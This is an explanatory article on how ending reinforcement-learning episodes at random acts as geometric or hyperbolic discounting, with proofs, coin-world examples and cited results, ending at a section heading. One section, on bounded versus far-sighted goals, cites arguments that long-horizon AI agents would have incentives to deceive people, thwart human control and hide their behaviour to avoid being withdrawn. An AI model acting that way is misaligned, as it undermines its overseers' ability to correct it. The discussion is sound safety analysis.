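# Random episode termination as implicit discounting in reinforcement learning

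## What does it mean to end a training episode at random?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a high score. Training usually takes place in episodes, which are separate runs with a start and an end. Under random episode termination, each run ends at a random step. In the simplest version, the trainer stops the run with the same small probability after every step, as if players rolled a die after each turn of a board game and stopped playing on a six. On average, a strategy scores the same under this rule as it would in an endless run where later points shrank by a fixed fraction per step. Researchers call this shrinking discounting, so random termination is an implicit way to discount.

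The equivalence applies to scores, not to what a program trained this way comes to value, which is less settled. The program might learn to disregard everything after the run ends, or it might learn that the future is risky but still give it as much weight as ever.

### A world with two actions

Suppose that at each step a program can either harvest, which yields 1 coin immediately, or invest, which yields 3 coins on the next step. Those 3 coins arrive whatever the program does on that next step, even if it invests again.

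*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary at book length. The program is the agent, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with, here the coins and the rule that pays them out. The agent's actions are harvesting and investing. The state is whatever about the present situation affects what can happen next. In the coin world, that is whether an investment is about to pay and, in some versions below, how much time is left. The reward is the number the agent receives after each step, here the number of coins paid. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, such as "always harvest" or "invest, unless an investment is about to pay". Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward.

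Language models fit the same scheme. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy as the model itself. An episode is one complete response. The reward is typically zero at every token until the last, when the whole answer receives a single score.

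The return is the total reward that follows a given moment. In a four-step episode, an agent that always harvests has a return of 4 from the start. An agent that always invests gets nothing on the first step and 3 coins on each of the other three, for a return of 9. Its fourth investment is wasted because the episode ends before it pays out.

A discounted return multiplies each reward by a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

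$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. At γ = 0.9, the 3 coins from an investment count as 2.7 at the moment of choice, so investing is better than harvesting 1 coin. At γ = 0.3 they count as 0.9, so harvesting is better. The two actions are worth the same at γ = 1/3. Only the present step's reward counts at γ = 0, while delayed rewards count in full at γ = 1, which according to Yang and colleagues is the usual setting for language models.

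Most environments involve chance, so agents have to work with averages. The value function gives the expected return from each state for an agent that follows a particular policy from then on. Many learning algorithms estimate this function and correct the estimate as rewards come in.

### Why trainers cut episodes short

The coin world has no natural end, because there is always another coin. Much of the theory allows the agent to keep collecting forever, but experimenters can't wait that long. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give this reason for the time limits in their software, a standard library of practice environments that applies such a limit by default.

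Cutting episodes short also gives the agent more varied experience. An agent left to run may stay in one part of its environment and learn only about that part, whereas frequent restarts from different places show it states it might not otherwise reach. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) treat this as a legitimate use of a time limit even when the trained agent is meant to run indefinitely. For language models, the limit is a maximum number of tokens, and a response ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches that maximum. Yang and colleagues list wasted computation and memory problems among the drawbacks of letting responses run too long.

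A trainer may stop an episode for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Gymnasium therefore distinguishes termination, where no more reward is available because the agent has won, crashed or otherwise finished, from truncation, where the trainer stops the run while more reward is still available. Learning algorithms can treat the two quite differently.

### Four ways for an episode to end

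How the episode ends, and what the agent knows about it, changes what the agent ought to do.

Suppose first that the episode has a fixed length and the agent can see a clock. With four steps to go, the best plan in the coin world is to invest three times and harvest on the last step, for 0 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 coins. The plan depends on the clock because the agent should invest on step three but harvest on step four, even though the coins look the same on both steps. Pardo and colleagues argue that when a time limit is part of the task, the trainer should therefore include the remaining time in the agent's observations.

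If the episode length is fixed but the clock is hidden, an agent whose policy responds only to whether an investment is about to pay can't tell the last step from the one before it. The best it can do is invest every time and collect 9 coins. As Pardo and colleagues point out, a fixed time limit looks random to such an agent, and the apparent odds of termination depend on its own behaviour. If it stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, it sees that state end the episode one time in T, but if it always leaves at once, it never sees the episode end there. An agent with a memory can count steps and, if the length never varies, work out over many episodes when the end comes. Experiments on language models sometimes use a fixed length without revealing it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), pairs of players met for 15 rounds of a game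 in which each can cooperate with the other or exploit it. The prompt gave the number of the current round but not how many would follow.

The trainer can also end the episode at random and announce the hazard, the probability p that the episode ends at the next step given that it has lasted so far. In the coin world, an investment then pays off with probability 1 − p and is worth 3(1 − p) coins on average, which is more than harvesting yields as long as p is below two thirds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes an experiment in which the prompt stated the total number of rounds in some matches. In others, it stated that the game would continue after each round with a fixed probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. With those probabilities, an investment in the coin world would be worth 0, 1.5 and 2.25 coins on average.

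The remaining ending is the unannounced random cutoff. Chance decides when the run stops, as before, but the agent gets no warning and isn't told the odds. Its only evidence of the cutoff is its record of rewards, in which some investments pay and others never do. If half of them never pay, an investment brings in 1.5 coins on average, and an agent that learns from that average will invest. It can make the right choice without knowing why some investments never paid.

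Random endings are also common outside training schemes. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) observes that the classical theory mostly assumes fixed or infinite run lengths, while many real ones are random because they depend on what happens during the run. For example, a robot that has to reach a target in noisy surroundings finishes when it gets there, and a better policy gets it there sooner. This differs from the basic case of an unannounced random cutoff, where the agent's actions don't affect the probability that the episode ends.

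### What training rewards and what a policy values

During training, the algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy so that actions similar to those that preceded a high return become more likely. No step of this procedure gives the agent an explicit goal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses the metaphor that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and contrasts this with the habit of reading the reward function as a statement of what the trained agent wants.

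A claim about what a policy values is then a claim about its choices across many situations, including ones that never came up in training. In this sense, a policy values coins if it tends to pick whatever brings in more coins even when the surroundings change. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of a model that a developer trains to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could learn that goal, or it could learn to maximize gold coins over all time. The two goals might earn the same reward, since the training signal doesn't depend on anything that happens after the tenth minute.

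AI safety researchers care how far ahead a system's goals reach because agents that plan over the long term have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, as Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. A system that has no goals beyond its current episode has less incentive to do this. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, such a system loses nothing when its developers withdraw it, so it has no reason to hide its behaviour to stay in use.

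If training in the coin world with a hazard of one half produces a policy that invests, at least three different goals could explain that choice.

A bounded goal gives full weight to outcomes before the cutoff and none to outcomes after it. For a policy with this goal, an investment is worth 1.5 coins, because it has an even chance of returning 3 coins before the cutoff.

An impatient goal values later outcomes less even when no cutoff threatens them. If each step of delay halves the weight of a coin, the 3 coins are again worth 1.5. The policy in this example responds to delay alone and makes no separate allowance for the cutoff. (If it made both adjustments it would count the same hazard twice, value the investment at 0.75 and harvest.)

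A far-sighted goal gives later outcomes full weight, including any that come after the cutoff. A policy with this goal values 3 future coins as 3 coins, but it has learned from experience that they turn up half the time, so their expected value is also 1.5.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish two things that a discount factor can represent in a real problem. The first is time preference, such as preferring to have money today, and the second is the risk of an ending the agent doesn't control, such as an engine failure or someone shutting down a robot. Both enter the formula as γ. An impatient goal includes the time preference, while a policy with a bounded or far-sighted goal responds only to the risk.

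The goals lead to different choices once the agent has information it lacked in training. The table shows how much an investment is worth under each goal. Harvesting is worth 1 coin in every case.

| What the agent knows | Bounded goal | Impatient goal | Far-sighted goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary training step, with a hazard of one half | 1.5, invests | 1.5, invests | 1.5, invests |
| The investment takes ten steps to pay, and no cutoff will come before then | 3, invests | about 0.003, harvests | 3, invests |
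| The cutoff comes right after this step, and the 3 coins will still arrive, though the trainer won't count them | 0, harvests | 1.5, invests | 3, invests |

A policy could also mix the two, ignoring rewards after the cutoff and discounting those before it. A policy that discounts much more steeply than the one in the table would harvest in every row.

The bottom row bears most directly on random termination. After many unannounced random cutoffs, the policy may have learned that reward ends at the cutoff, or only that later reward is uncertain. If it has learned that reward ends there, coins that come after the cutoff are worth nothing to it, and learning that this is the last step should make it stop investing. If it has learned only that later reward is uncertain, it still has its far-sighted goal. Learning that this is the last step, together with good grounds for thinking that the coins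 will still come, then removes the only risk in investing. The agent never faced this choice in training, because the cutoffs came without warning and it never knew when a step was its last.

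## Why does a constant chance of ending equal geometric discounting?

Suppose a trainer pays an agent 1 coin at every step and, after each payment, ends the episode with probability 0.1. The agent always gets the first coin. It gets the second with probability 0.9, because the episode must continue after the first payment, and the third with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the episode must continue twice. On average the agent collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 coins. The sum would be the same for an agent that received a coin at every step forever, with each coin worth 0.9 times as much as the one before.

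The match holds for other rewards too, under a few conditions that are easy to miss when every reward is 1 coin.

### Counting the draws each reward has to survive

Let $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the rewards the agent would receive if nobody ever stopped the run. They can be random, since the environment and the policy may both involve chance. Now add the cutoff. After each reward the trainer ends the episode with probability p, and N is the number of rewards the agent has collected by then. To collect the reward at delay t, the agent has to get through t draws, so

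$$P(N > t) = (1-p)^t.$$

The survival function, the probability that an episode is still running after t steps, is (1 − p)^t because the hazard p, the chance of ending, is the same at every step. If the hazard changed between steps, the survival function would be a product of t factors that are not all equal, and no single discount factor would reproduce it.

The agent's total is easier to handle as an endless sum with a switch, $\mathbf{1}[N > t]$, that equals 1 for rewards before the cutoff and 0 for the rest:

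$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}[N > t]\, r_t.$$

The proof assumes that the trainer counts nothing after the cutoff. Mansour (1999), in *The Expected Discounted Sum Return Function*, expresses this by setting every state's final value to 0. This assumption is slightly stronger than necessary for comparing policies. A fixed bonus at the cutoff would raise every policy's average by the same amount, because every episode eventually ends and gives the bonus once. A bonus that depended on the agent's final state could change which policy is best.

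The next step takes the average over all episodes and moves it inside the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}[N > t]\, r_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[N > t]\, r_t\big].$$

Because the sum has infinitely many terms, this swap needs a justification, and bounded rewards are enough. If no reward is larger than M in size, the expected total size of the rewards the agent collects is at most M + (1−p)M + (1−p)²M + … = M/p. Since this is finite, Fubini's theorem permits the swap. Mansour gives the same bound for his version.

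The equality can fail if rewards are unbounded. Take p = 1/2 and let the reward at delay t be $(-2)^t/(t+1)$, so the rewards are 1, −1, 4/3, −2, …. The discounted sum is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges to about 0.69. The undiscounted total has no expected value. Long episodes are rare, but their totals are so large that the positive totals contribute infinity to the average and the negative totals contribute minus infinity.

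One step remains, which is to split each term into a probability and an average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[N > t]\, r_t\big] = P(N > t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] = (1-p)^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t].$$

The equivalence holds only if the cutoff is independent of the states the agent visits and the actions it takes. Fox's derivation in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), which adds up costs instead of rewards, shows why. It averages the cost at each step over only the runs that are still going. If the chance of ending doesn't depend on states or actions, those runs are a representative sample of all runs, so the average is the same as it would be without cutoffs. If some states ended episodes more often than others, the remaining runs would be a biased sample. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore warn that a constant γ may be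 inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions.

Independence is a strong assumption in many applications. *Markov Decision Processes on Borel Spaces with Total Cost and Random Horizon* (Cruz-Suárez, Ilhuicatzi-Roldán and Montes-de-Oca, 2013) states it explicitly and treats it as natural in models of bankruptcy, engineering failure and the extinction of a natural resource. But a firm's borrowing normally affects its chance of going bankrupt, and a fishing fleet's catch affects whether the fish survive. The assumption is much easier to satisfy when a trainer ends episodes with a random number generator.

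Putting the steps together, with γ = 1 − p:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The left side is the average undiscounted total reward with random cutoffs, and the right side is the average discounted total reward without them. This equality holds for every policy, so the two objectives rank policies identically.

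Versions of this result can look inconsistent because authors number the steps differently. Mansour and Fox start N at 1 and add up N rewards, while Ribera Borrell and colleagues start it at 0 and add up N + 1, but the first reward is certain in both cases. If the trainer also made a draw before the first reward, the episode would have to continue through t + 1 draws to reach the reward at delay t, and the whole sum would be multiplied by 1 − p. The coin-per-step example would then be worth 9 coins instead of 10. Every policy would lose the same fraction, so their ranking wouldn't change, but measured returns could differ from a formula by 10%.

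### Adding a state that pays nothing

Mansour gives a second form of the argument, which changes the environment rather than the length of the run. He adds a state, which he compares to a black hole, that pays a reward of 0 and that the agent can never leave. Every action in any other state leads there with probability p, and he multiplies the original transition probabilities by 1 − p so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The run now goes on forever, but the agent earns nothing after entering the added state.

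The value of a state s under a fixed policy is the reward there plus the expected value of wherever the agent goes next:

$$V(s) = r(s) + (1-p)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s') + p \cdot 0.$$

Here $P(s' \mid s)$ is the original probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, and r(s) is the average reward in s. Drop the last term, write γ for 1 − p, and this is the Bellman equation for the discounted value in the original environment. (A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it.)

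Both value functions therefore solve the same equation, and they are equal because it has only one bounded solution. If d is the largest gap between any two bounded solutions in any state, substituting both into the right-hand side multiplies that gap by at most 1 − p. But the substitution leaves each solution unchanged, so the gap is still d, which is possible only if d = 0.

In the coin world, harvesting yields 1 coin immediately and investing yields 3 on the next step. At p = 0.1, always harvesting is worth V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. If the agent always invests, the value when an investment is about to pay is V = 3 + 0.9V, so V = 30. At the start, when nothing is about to pay, the value is 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. Weighting each payoff by the probability of surviving to collect it also gives 3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 27.

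The added state also shows why the agent doesn't need to track time. The probability of entering that state is p at step 1 and still p at step 51, so surviving 50 steps gives the agent no information about how many steps remain. An action that is best in some state early in an episode is still best there later.

### From two-player games to a lemma

The result comes from game theory. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced two-player zero-sum games in which the players move through a set of states and choose their actions simultaneously. In every state, the game has a positive probability of ending after any pair of actions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state, and the positive probability of ending means that play ends with probability 1 and expected payoffs are finite.

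Shapley could therefore add up payoffs without discounting them. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) shows that the expected total can't exceed M/s, where M is the largest payoff and s is the smallest stopping probability anywhere in the game. The proof that Shapley's games have a solution uses the same shrinking gap as the black-hole argument, with 1 − s as the factor.

The stopping probabilities in these games could differ between states and actions. Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, cites Shapley for the result that when they are all equal, the total income in the stopping game is equivalent to the discounted income in a related game that never stops. Discounting is therefore a special case of random stopping in this framework.

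A stochastic game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent model in reinforcement learning, if one of the two players is a dummy. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes this for games without an end. Ribera Borrell and colleagues trace the single-agent equivalence to Cyrus Derman in 1970. Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994) states it as Proposition 5.3.1, with a geometrically distributed horizon that is independent of the process.

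Cruz-Suárez and colleagues later generalised that proposition by keeping the independence assumption but allowing the horizon to have any distribution. They showed that the weight on each step's cost is then the probability of lasting that long. If costs are bounded, a finite average length is enough to keep the expected total finite, and a constant hazard always meets that condition because the average length is 1/p. In a later lemma, Ribera Borrell and colleagues kept the geometric distribution before developing a theory of runs whose length depends on the agent's behaviour.

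They also conclude from the lemma that a discounted problem with an infinite horizon can be seen as one whose runs have no maximum length but end with probability 1. Fox goes further and calls it a mistake to think of the discounted setting as having an infinite horizon. That seems too strong, because the algebra works in both directions, and a discounted objective fits an endless run just as well.

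### How the hazard changes a choice

Suppose an agent chooses between a prize of 5 that arrives after one step and a prize of 10 that arrives after eight. If the episode has a chance p = 0.1 of ending at each step, the smaller prize is worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.50 on average and the larger one 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30, so the agent should take the smaller. At p = 0.05 the values are 4.75 and 6.63, so it should wait. The preference switches at p ≈ 0.094, where the chance of surviving the seven extra steps is one half.

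Only the seven-step gap between the prizes matters, so under a constant hazard, delaying both equally never reverses the agent's choice. If both prizes move ten steps further away, arriving after 11 and 18 steps, their values at p = 0.1 fall to 1.57 and 1.50. The smaller prize is still worth more, by the same ratio.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), summarizes how far ahead a discount factor reaches. With random cutoffs it equals 1/p, the average number of rewards in an episode. A reward of 1 per step is also worth 1/p in total, which is why that example came to 10 at p = 0.1.

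| Hazard p | Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Fox describes the contribution of later steps as negligible on the scale of the effective horizon, but this is only a rough guide. For a steady reward at γ = 0.9, the steps after the first ten still account for 35% of the total value. The remaining share drops to about 4% after 30 steps and 0.5% after 50. A large enough reward can matter even well beyond the effective horizon. At the same γ, a prize of 1,000 that arrives after 40 steps is worth 14.8, more than a coin at every step forever.

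The average episode is longer than the typical one. When p = 0.1, the average is ten steps, but more than half of all episodes end within seven. A few very long episodes raise the average, and about one in a hundred lasts more than 44 steps.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that the expected return equals the average number of steps in an episode multiplied by the average reward over all the steps the agent takes. For the policy that always invests, one step in ten is the first step of an episode and pays nothing, while the other nine pay 3 coins each. The average is therefore 2.7 coins per step, or 27 coins over an average episode of ten steps. A higher hazard lowers this policy's expected return in two ways, because episodes get shorter and a larger share of the steps are unpaid first steps. At p = 0.5, the average episode has two steps and the average reward is 1.5 coins per step, for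 an expected return of 3 coins.

### The same average with a different spread

The theorem equates two averages, but the totals behind them can look very different. Consider again a reward of 1 per step at p = 0.1. Without cutoffs, the discounted total is 10 every time. With cutoffs, the undiscounted total equals the number of steps the episode happened to last. It is 1 coin in a tenth of episodes and more than 20 in about an eighth of them. The standard deviation is

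$$\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{p} = \frac{\sqrt{0.9}}{0.1} \approx 9.5,$$

which is almost as large as the average itself.

Random termination makes value estimates noisy. An experimenter who estimates this policy's value by averaging episode totals needs about 90 episodes for a standard error of 1 coin, and about 9,000 for 0.1. A single uninterrupted run of 100 steps, with rewards discounted afterwards, gives the value to within a thousandth of a coin. The difference is usually smaller because most environments have randomness of their own. Still, Ribera Borrell and colleagues caution that the equivalence holds only in expectation and that its numerical implications may need further study.

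The spread also matters unless the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it considers only the average. A risk-averse agent will accept a lower average in return for less uncertainty. Economists usually model this with a utility function that flattens as the total grows. With a square-root utility, for example, 4 coins are only twice as good as 1.

Suppose an agent with that utility function can choose between 9 coins now, with nothing afterwards, and 1 coin per step. In the discounted world without cutoffs, the stream has a guaranteed total of 10. Its utility is √10, about 3.16, compared with √9 = 3 for the lump sum, so the agent takes the stream. In the world with cutoffs at p = 0.1, the stream's average utility is only about 2.86, the same as for a guaranteed 8.2 coins, so the agent takes the 9 coins. A risk-neutral agent would take the stream in both worlds.

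An algorithm that maximizes expected return is risk-neutral about reward, so the theorem applies to its objective. It doesn't automatically apply to people, which is a problem for economists who use random endings to imitate infinitely long games in the laboratory. *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo, 2012) compares three ways of paying participants. In theory, paying for every period reproduces the discounted objective if participants are risk-neutral, and paying only for the last period reproduces it whatever their attitude to risk.

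It may seem strange that a single payment can stand in for the whole sum. The reason is that the last step falls at delay t with probability p(1−p)^t, so the average reward at the last step is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} p\,(1-p)^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t],$$

which is p times the discounted sum. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, uses this as the probabilistic interpretation of discounting: the player's whole reward is the payoff of one last stage, drawn from a geometric distribution. Because only one payment ever counts, a participant applies the utility function to that payment alone. Replace each reward in the formula by its utility and the weights stay the same. When participants receive the sum of all periods, they apply the utility function to the sum, and a curved utility function no longer splits into one term per period.

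The remaining scheme that Sherstyuk and colleagues compare pays for one period chosen at random from those played, which creates a bias towards the present. The first period is certain to be chosen in a one-period game and has a smaller chance in longer games. Later periods can be chosen only in games long enough to include them. At p = 0.1, the second period gets about 61% of the weight of the first, compared with 90% under geometric discounting.

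### Discounting on top of cutoffs

A trainer can cut episodes at random and also set a discount factor in the learning algorithm. If the algorithm treats each cutoff as a real end with no reward after it, the two effects multiply. A reward at delay t arrives with probability (1−p)^t and then counts for γ^t of its face value, so its weight is

$$\big[\gamma\,(1-p)\big]^t.$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a termination probability of p = 0.01 per step, the combined factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Discounting or termination alone would give an effective horizon of 100 steps, but together they give about 50. When the two horizons are very different, the combined horizon is close to the shorter one. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, the combined factor is 0.891, which shortens the horizon only from 10 steps to about 9.

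Combining a hazard with a discount factor can change which policy is best. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a prize of 5 after one step and a prize of 10 after eight. With either a hazard of 0.05 or a discount factor of 0.95 alone, the agent should wait for the larger prize. Together they give a factor of 0.9025, which makes the smaller prize worth 4.51 and the larger one 4.40, so the agent should take the smaller.

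If the discount factor γ represents time preference, the product of γ and 1 − p is the right per-step weight. But if the trainer chose γ = 0.99 to represent a 1% risk of ending that the environment already applies, the objective counts that risk twice. Setting γ to 1 restores the intended horizon of 100 steps. For a shorter horizon, the trainer can find γ by dividing the intended overall factor by 1 − p. For example, a 50-step horizon needs an overall factor of 0.98, so with p = 0.01, γ is about 0.9899. With γ at most 1, the horizon cannot exceed 1/p, so a trainer who wants a longer one has to cut episodes less often.

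## What if the chance of ending is not constant or not known?

Suppose a trainer sets each episode's length in advance by drawing a number from 1 to 20, with every number equally likely, and doesn't tell the agent the result. The cutoff is still random and the agent can't influence it, but the chance of ending now changes as the episode runs. It is 1 in 20 after the first reward and 1 in 10 after the eleventh, and the episode is certain to end if it reaches the twentieth. A non-geometric discount function can reproduce this pattern, but a geometric one can't.

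### Every length distribution is a discount function

The proof for a constant hazard needed the hazard to be constant at only one point, where it wrote the survival function as (1 − p)^t. If N is again the number of rewards in an episode, the general version leaves the survival function as it is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} P(N > t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t].$$

Each reward's weight is the chance that the episode lasts long enough to collect it, as Cruz-Suárez and colleagues found for costs. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) build a learning algorithm on this equivalence. They also show the converse, that any discount function that starts at 1, never rises and has a finite sum corresponds to some distribution of episode lengths. The function's value at each step is the chance that an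 episode reaches that step, and its drop from one step to the next is the chance that the episode ends between them.

The values of the survival function add up to the mean number of rewards per episode, so the sum is finite only if that mean is finite. If the mean is infinite, an agent that gets 1 coin per step and an agent that gets 2 both have an infinite expected return, so the objective can't be used to rank them. This can happen even if every episode ends. Suppose the chance of lasting beyond t rewards is 1/(1+t). Half of all episodes then stop after one reward and 99% stop within 99, but the mean is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Squaring each term would make the sum finite.

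When the trainer draws episode lengths uniformly from 1 to T, the weight at delay t is 1 − t/T, which falls linearly to zero at t = T. In the earlier choice between a prize of 5 after one step and a prize of 10 after eight, with T = 20, the prizes are worth 4.75 and 6.00 on the first step, so the agent should wait for the larger one. If it gets the same offer on step 11, they are worth 4.50 and 2.00, so it should take the smaller one. The values are equal if the offer comes on step 6.

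To act well here, the agent has to know how many steps have passed. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a separate value for each step, and their algorithm works backwards through the episode with a modified Bellman equation:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \frac{P(N > t+1)}{P(N > t)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big] \right\}.$$

The fraction is the chance that the episode continues for one more step, given that it has lasted this long. If the chance of ending is a constant p, this fraction is always 1 − p, so one value per state is enough.

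Knowing the mean length isn't enough either. The draw from 1 to 20 has a mean of 10.5. A constant hazard with the same mean makes the two prizes worth 4.52 and 4.49 on the first step, so the agent should narrowly prefer the smaller prize. Mandal and colleagues found a similar effect in Taxi, a practice environment on a five-by-five grid. When episodes had a constant hazard and a mean length of 20, their algorithm did better over 100 episodes than standard algorithms that assumed a fixed length of 10, 20 or 30. With some length distributions that were more spread out, it only matched the best of these.

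They also cover the case in which the distribution is unknown to the algorithm. The algorithm then estimates the survival function from the share of past episodes that reached each step, so an agent can in principle estimate the chance of a cutoff from experience.

### An unknown hazard gives a hyperbola

The hazard may also be constant within an episode but unknown to the agent. Peter Sozou studied this case in 1998, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) applied his result to reinforcement learning.

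Sozou used a continuous hazard rate λ, for which the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). The hazard per step is then 1 − e^(−λ), which is close to λ when λ is small. Since the agent doesn't know λ, it needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before it has any evidence. Sozou's main example is the exponential prior, with density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). It has a mean of k and makes low rates more likely than high ones. The chance of surviving t steps is the average over all the rates:

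$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(1/k + t)}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1/k + t} = \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists have long used to describe the choices of people, rats and pigeons. It starts much like geometric discounting but has a far longer tail. At k = 0.2, a reward one step away has a weight of 0.83, compared with 0.82 for a known rate of 0.2. At 50 steps, the weights are 0.09 and 0.00005. The tail is long because episodes that last 50 steps mostly have a low hazard.

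Different priors over the hazard produce different discount curves. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, restate the result for gamma distributions, a family that includes the exponential prior and also narrower ones. With any gamma prior, the discount rate falls with delay, but it falls more slowly when the prior is narrower. In the limit where the agent knows the hazard exactly, discounting becomes geometric again.

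With hyperbolic discounting, delaying two prizes equally can reverse the agent's choice, which cannot happen with a constant known hazard. At k = 0.2, a prize of 5 after one step is worth 5/1.2 = 4.17 and a prize of 10 after eight steps is worth 10/2.6 = 3.85, so the agent takes the smaller prize. If both prizes are delayed by ten more steps, they are worth 5/3.2 = 1.56 and 10/4.6 = 2.17, so the agent prefers the larger one.

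The agent makes both of these choices at the start of an episode, so they don't show that it will change its mind as the prizes get closer. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) illustrates the difference with a tax return. In February, many people would rather do a seven-hour job on April 1 than an eight-hour job on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they put it off. Sozou's model predicts that people should instead become more determined to do the job early, because the longer it goes without disappearing, the lower the hazard probably is.

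An agent that has chosen the more distant prize of 10 and then survived ten steps has good evidence that the hazard is low. Its expected hazard rate has fallen from 0.2 to 1/15, and its discount function is now 1/(1 + t/15). The prizes, now one and eight steps away, are worth 4.69 and 6.52, so it keeps to its plan. Halevy (2005) proves a general version of this in *Diminishing Impatience*. Whatever the pattern of hazards, an agent that updates its survival odds on evidence by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans if and only if its pure time preference is geometric.

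An agent that restarted the original curve at every step would abandon its plan. After ten steps, it would again value the prizes at 4.17 and 3.85 and switch to the smaller prize.

### Choosing a path under a hidden hazard

Fedus and colleagues study a setting where the environment draws a hazard rate at the start of each episode, keeps it fixed until the end and never reveals it. They prove that if the rates follow Sozou's exponential distribution, a policy's expected undiscounted return with random termination equals its hyperbolically discounted return without it. The proof applies Sozou's integral to each reward.

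Whether discounting is geometric depends on when the environment draws the hazard. If it drew a new hazard at every step, the average chance of survival would be the same each time and discounting would be geometric. If it kept one hazard for all episodes, the agent could learn it from experience, and discounting would again be geometric.

Hyperbolic values are awkward to learn because the usual Bellman equation applies the same discount factor at every step. Fedus and colleagues instead have the agent learn values for many discount factors at once, then take a weighted sum of them. This works because the hyperbola is an average of geometric curves.

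They tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent chooses one path at the start of each episode and makes no other decisions. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, so path 4 gives 4 after 16 steps and path 10 gives 10 after 100. The agent trained with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard. During evaluation, the environment drew a hazard rate for each episode from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent received the full, undiscounted reward if it survived to the end of the path.

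The hyperbolic agent's estimates of each path's value had a mean squared error of 0.002. For agents with a single discount factor, the error ranged from 0.566 to 2.809. One of these, with γ = 0.975, picked the right path, but its estimates for the other paths were poor. The formulas give true values of 2.22 for path 4 and 1.67 for path 10, whereas discounting at 0.975 gives 2.67 and 0.80. If this agent had to choose between path 10 and a small prize nearby, it could easily choose wrongly.

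Hyperbolic discounting helped a great deal when the agent's prior was right, but only a little or not at all when it was wrong. The error rose to 0.814 with k at half its true value and to 1.281 with k at four times its true value, both worse than the best single discount factor. With k at twice its true value, the error was 0.493, slightly better than the best single discount factor. When the environment drew hazards from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

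Fedus and colleagues also tried their agent on Atari games, where it often beat a strong baseline. But an agent that learned the same set of values and acted on a single discount factor did about as well, so the gain seems to come from learning over many horizons at once rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

Pathworld also leaves out learning from survival, which matters for longer tasks. The agent makes its only decision before it has survived a single step, so it can't use its survival as evidence.

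### What surviving tells the agent

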